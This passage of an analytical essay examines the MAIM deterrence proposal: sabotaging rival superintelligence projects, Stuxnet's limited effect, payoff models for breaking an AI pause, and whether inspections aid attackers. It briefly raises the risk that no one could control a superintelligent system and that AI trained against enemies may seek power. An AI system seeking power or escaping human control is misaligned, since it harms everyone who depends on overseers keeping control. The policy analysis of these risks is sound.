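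Within months, Iran had replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. Its stock of enriched uranium grew throughout 2010, and in February of that year Iran began enriching to almost 20 per cent, a big step closer to weapons grade. American officials told *The New York Times* in 2012 that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but other experts, some of them in government, doubted it. Iran kept adding centrifuges and limited its programme only in the deal that followed the oil sanctions. Stuxnet may have delayed the programme, but there is little sign that it changed Iran's course.

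Secrecy was part of the reason. The attackers reportedly wanted Iranian engineers to blame faulty equipment, and engineers who believe that will repair the equipment and carry on. Sabotage can deter a government that doesn't know who is responsible, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but only if the government at least suspects sabotage and knows what it could do to make it stop.

If an attack disabled the same share of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32 days instead of 29. To stretch the run to seven months, the attacker would have to disable 86 per cent of the chips and keep them disabled. A delay that long would matter because the American lead over China is only about six and a half months. Stuxnet disabled a far smaller share, and it had to hit only one plant.

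Copies of a finished model could survive the attack, but copying can also hurt the leader if a rival steals the model. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could probably steal an American superintelligence and so avoid being dominated. The paper's defender replied that such a theft is a kind of maiming, since it narrows the American lead. That reply makes sense if the fear is domination, but if the fear is that nobody can control the system, theft makes things worse because two governments then have it.

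The threat may also weaken with time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that better algorithms and chips reduce the need for huge data centres, and that developers are learning to spread training over many sites. They conclude that sabotage might slow AI for a while but could hardly stop it permanently. Gan cites them on this and offers his shrinking response window as a way to measure it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect AI systems to get good at finding and repairing security flaws in their own projects. Even in recent wars, countries with strong cyber forces have seldom severely damaged a chosen target by cyberattack. If such attacks become harder still, missiles may be the only option for a government that wants to stop its rival.

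Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project is expensive and slows research, and that a rival that refuses inspection and builds bunkers reveals its intentions. But a company would also harden its data centres to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models. Everyone should want that protection, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence of a plan for world domination.

### Why not try anyway?

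Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

The payoffs in Gan's model show how much this matters, although he didn't use them for this purpose. A country gets 2.5 if both sides keep the pause and 3.2 if its secret breakout succeeds. Suppose instead that sabotage ends the breakout early enough to avoid extra danger, and the pause then continues. The cheater still enjoys the benefits of the pause but has paid 0.8 for development instead of 0.2, so it ends up with 1.9. If *p* is the chance that its project escapes sabotage, cheating pays when

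p × 3.2 + (1 − p) × 1.9 > 2.5,

which means when *p* is above 46 per cent. To deter the breakout, sabotage would therefore have to work at least 54 per cent of the time. The threat to resume racing needed only a 32 per cent chance of discovery, because it takes away the benefits of the pause as well.

An early attack is safer for the attacker but deters even less, because the cheater has spent less by then. If the cheater had spent only a tenth of the extra money, sabotage would have to work 92 per cent of the time to deter cheating.

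Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat is useful even if a government goes ahead with its project anyway. That government would have to spend money on defence that could have gone into research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. MIRI, however, concludes that if sabotage would only delay a project that could lead to world domination, a rival trying to deter it would also have to threaten to attack things other than AI as punishment. That is much more likely to lead to a war.

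### Daring to attack

A threat to sabotage a rival's project is credible only if the rival's own threats would not deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. China's leaders might fear American dominance and still prefer that risk to the risk of retaliation.

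Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as defence against it. They expect opinion to shift towards this view as officials grasp the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare such operations anyway as part of their job. But a president would have to decide whether to order one against a nuclear power over a training run that most of the world regards as ordinary business.

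Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. They borrow a saying about nuclear weapons, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. If one government thinks training is business as usual and the other thinks it is an act of war, the first will not realise they disagree until its data centre is sabotaged.

Escalating step by step might help, since a government that has carried out small attacks is easier to believe when it threatens larger ones. But the small attacks that governments could easily believe in do little lasting harm, and a threat to launch a missile strike, which might do enough damage, is hard to believe. The threat is far more convincing against a Gulf state that hosts a forbidden project, because the United States and China could attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. They could also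 cut off its supply of chips.

A weaker nuclear power could be a more dangerous attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has little AI industry of its own, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading projects.

### Safety for those who hold back

The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to give up its project only if it expects the attacks to stop once it does. In the tabletop exercises, sabotage was part of the competition and continued whatever the other side did. An unclear red line makes this worse, since a government that doesn't know what is forbidden can't know when it is safe from attack. Rivals would also be tempted to damage a lawful project for commercial reasons and claim they were acting as a precaution.

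RAND researchers have since proposed other ways to promote stability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by what steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr and Mueller were Rehman's two co-authors on the earlier critique.

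Making AI projects resilient to attack would undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. During the Cold War, submarines made a surprise nuclear attack pointless because enough missiles would survive it, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing everything. Resilient AI projects might calm a crisis in the same way. But they would also make enforcement harder, because a data centre built to survive a panicked attack would also survive a justified one. Resilience is the better policy if the greatest danger is a war over AI, but not if the greatest danger is superintelligence itself, because it would protect the projects trying to build it.

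### Sabotage without an agreement and within one

Sabotage can replace an agreement, or it can be the final penalty for breaking one. Without an agreement, each government chooses its own red line, judges its own evidence and decides when to stop. Scher and colleagues include sabotage in an agreement as one of their Protective Actions, with the red line set as a compute limit in FLOP. Because the violator would have accepted that limit in advance, it could hardly claim to be surprised, but it could still retaliate if it had nuclear weapons.

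Abecassis helped write that draft a few months after arguing that sabotage only causes delay. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the value of a delay depends on where the limit is set. A three-month delay merely postpones the disaster if the limit is close to superintelligence, but if the limit is far below it, governments have time to cut off chips, press for inspections and negotiate.

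Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage will lead to agreement. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and block violations, and that the threat of an attack gives a government the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds the second argument circular. To make the threat, a government needs a red line whose crossing it can detect, but it can't detect that without inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, and the government would have to distrust whatever the rival then chose to reveal. Offering benefits for joining, as MIRI also suggests, seems more likely to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, while the threat of sabotage is better suited to deterring it from expelling them later.

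Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation and deterrence together. They revise the payoffs in the argument that racing is rational whatever the rival does. In their view, the dangers of a race make racing less valuable, winning may not bring total dominance, and cooperation makes mutual restraint safer.

| Outcome for a country | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
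|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but in the right-hand column it does best by copying its rival. There, if *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so a country should hold back when *q* is at least one third. The payoffs are meant only to show a ranking, so the one-third threshold is illustrative. But the different ranking in the right-hand column makes the problem much easier, because a government then needs reasonable confidence that its rival will hold back and no longer has to overcome its own wish to cheat.

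Enforcement is supposed to provide that confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to quite small violations. They found few concrete proposals that would sway major powers, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. They expect limited, agreed enforcement to carry little risk of war, unlike a threat of sabotage made outside an agreement.

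Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see how deterrence and cooperation could help each other. Deterrence could give researchers more time to solve technical problems, and cooperation would let them achieve more in that time. But the hostility could instead ruin the cooperation. Rivals under constant threat might also train their AI systems to defeat an enemy, which is a poor way to get systems that don't seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore firmly recommend cooperation but leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. That seems right for sabotage without a treaty. Under a treaty, the question is less open, because frightened governments would keep the option of sabotage anyway.

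### Do inspections give an attacker a list of targets?

An agreed inspection system would make sabotage more accurate. Inspectors could show that a suspicious data centre was serving hospitals or answering customers' questions, which might prevent an attack based on bad intelligence. They could also confirm that a violator had stopped, so the attacks could end.

They would also learn much that would be useful to an attacker. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can itself threaten a country's security. In early 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's security services. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings. Gan's own model includes the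 resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk of openness.

A list of addresses would reveal little new about the largest data centres, since they are visible in satellite images and research institutes publish their locations. Information about what happens inside them is more sensitive. The MIRI draft and Plan A would also move nearly all chips into declared sites, so each country's rival would know exactly where most of its compute was. Supporters of MAIM would see this as an advantage, because each side could then hurt the other. Generals would probably want to keep some chips off the list, which would violate the agreement.

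An agreement could reduce the risk of sabotage partly by limiting what inspectors learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat leaks of sensitive information as a central obstacle to verification, and want methods that show compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Chips that signed records of their own work would help, because inspectors would need to see less of the building. The agreement could also keep inspectors away from power and security systems unless they had a specific reason to see them.

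Even a complete list would cover only the sites a government had declared, and a violator would more likely use one it hadn't. If inspectors had counted nearly every chip in China, the United States might learn that 10,000 were missing, but it would still have to find the site where they were being used.
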